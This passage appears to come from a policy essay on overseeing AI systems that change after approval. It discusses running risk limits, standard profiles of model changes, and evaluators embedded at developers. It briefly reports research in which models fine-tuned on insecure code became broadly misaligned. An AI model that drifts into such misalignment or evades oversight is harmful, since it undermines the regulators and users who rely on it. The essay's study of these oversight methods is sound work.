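R(T) = Σ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(aₜ*)], summed from t = 1 to T

Here ℓ is the loss from a decision, aₜ is the action taken at time t, and aₜ* is the action that would have been best. If each decision is tested separately, a series of slightly late treatments could pass every test and still add up to serious harm.

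Chakraborty illustrates the first two measures with a simulated model over 12 months. The model's ranking score stays around 0.83, but its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and its conditional value-at-risk rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both pass their limits by month six. This is a toy example with the decline built in, so it shows what the measures can reveal but not how often they would be needed.

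Running limits are attractive for adaptive systems because nobody has to decide whether a change was "substantial". But they need prompt, reliable data on outcomes, which hospitals often lack. At a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month, the worst 5% is two patients, so the monthly figure would vary widely by chance. Regret is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how a patient would have done with a different treatment. Total regret also can't go down, since no decision beats the best one in hindsight. Under a fixed cap, even a very good alarm would eventually have to be switched off, so a regulator would need to limit how fast regret grows.

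Chakraborty acknowledges that medical data are sparse and that continuous monitoring could be too expensive for some hospitals. Chakraborty doesn't say where the limits should be, and makers and regulators would probably disagree most about that.

### Standard descriptions of each change

A cheaper reform would be to make companies describe every change in the same terms. "Fine-tuning", for example, can mean adjusting all of a model's parameters or training a small add-on. Afdideh and colleagues suggest a profile that answers six questions. For yearly retraining of a sepsis alarm, it might look like this:

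| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changes? | The model's parameters |
| Why? | To correct for drift |
| What data does it need? | New patient records, added over time |
| How long does the change last? | Permanently, on a fixed schedule |
| How much of the model changes? | All of it |
| What type of model is it? | Traditional machine learning |

A regulator could use such profiles to find every product that had gone through a particular kind of change, for instance after that change had caused trouble elsewhere. The profiles would also cover methods of changing a model that use very little computing power, which the EU's one-third threshold for modified general-purpose models can miss.

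Afdideh and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't decide which changes need a new approval. It also leaves out output filters and human review, which can affect safety as much as the model does. More seriously, a profile records how a company changed a model but not how the model's behaviour changed. Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code. Both kinds could have had the same six answers in their profiles, but only the models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned.

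### Evaluators inside the developer

Outside evaluators usually see a model only shortly before release, if at all. A developer could instead host embedded evaluators, who would have access like that of its employees for months or years. They would be similar to the government examiners who work inside large banks.

The main benefit for overseeing gradual change would be continuity. An outside evaluator who stays at a company for a year could compare internal versions, see unpublished tests and talk to the staff who ran them. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have heard the expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release.

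The hardest question would probably be who may redact the evaluators' reports. A developer has legitimate secrets, including details that could help a competitor or an attacker. But if the developer can remove whatever it considers confidential, readers may get a conclusion without the evidence they need to check it.

Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas an invited evaluator may hesitate to be harsh for fear of losing access. A law could reduce this problem by guaranteeing access and giving a regulator the unredacted report. The main cost would be skilled staff, because embedded evaluators need to understand the models about as well as the people who build them.

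### Which approaches need a narrow task?

The lender's gate and the limits on risk both work only if someone knows which answers were right. EASA's approach requires a list of the conditions a system will encounter. All three suit a runway warning or a sepsis alarm much better than a general-purpose assistant, whose goals, such as being helpful, depend heavily on context.

Research has done little to close this gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and put 105 under behaviour but only 14 under whether a system's validity holds over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the work, but a regulator that wanted running limits for agents would have few methods to choose from.

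A ban on learning in use could apply to general-purpose models. If it covered only the weights, it would burden companies little, because they rarely let the weights change between releases, but it would miss stored memory and new instructions. If it covered those as well, it would prohibit features that many people use every day. The system view is hard to apply to a product that people use in millions of different settings, although a regulator could apply it to one use at a time, such as marking exams at a university.

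Update certificates, standard descriptions and embedded evaluators can be used for any model because they examine the developer's work and don't require a complete list of right answers. They could also be combined. A developer could give each combination of model, system prompt and tools its own identification number, as carmakers do for approved software, and publish a short profile of every change. Embedded evaluators could check that the numbers and profiles were accurate. A company that rents the model would then at least know when the model had changed and could rerun its own tests. A lender or a hospital can limit those tests to the tasks it uses the model for, even though the model can do many others.
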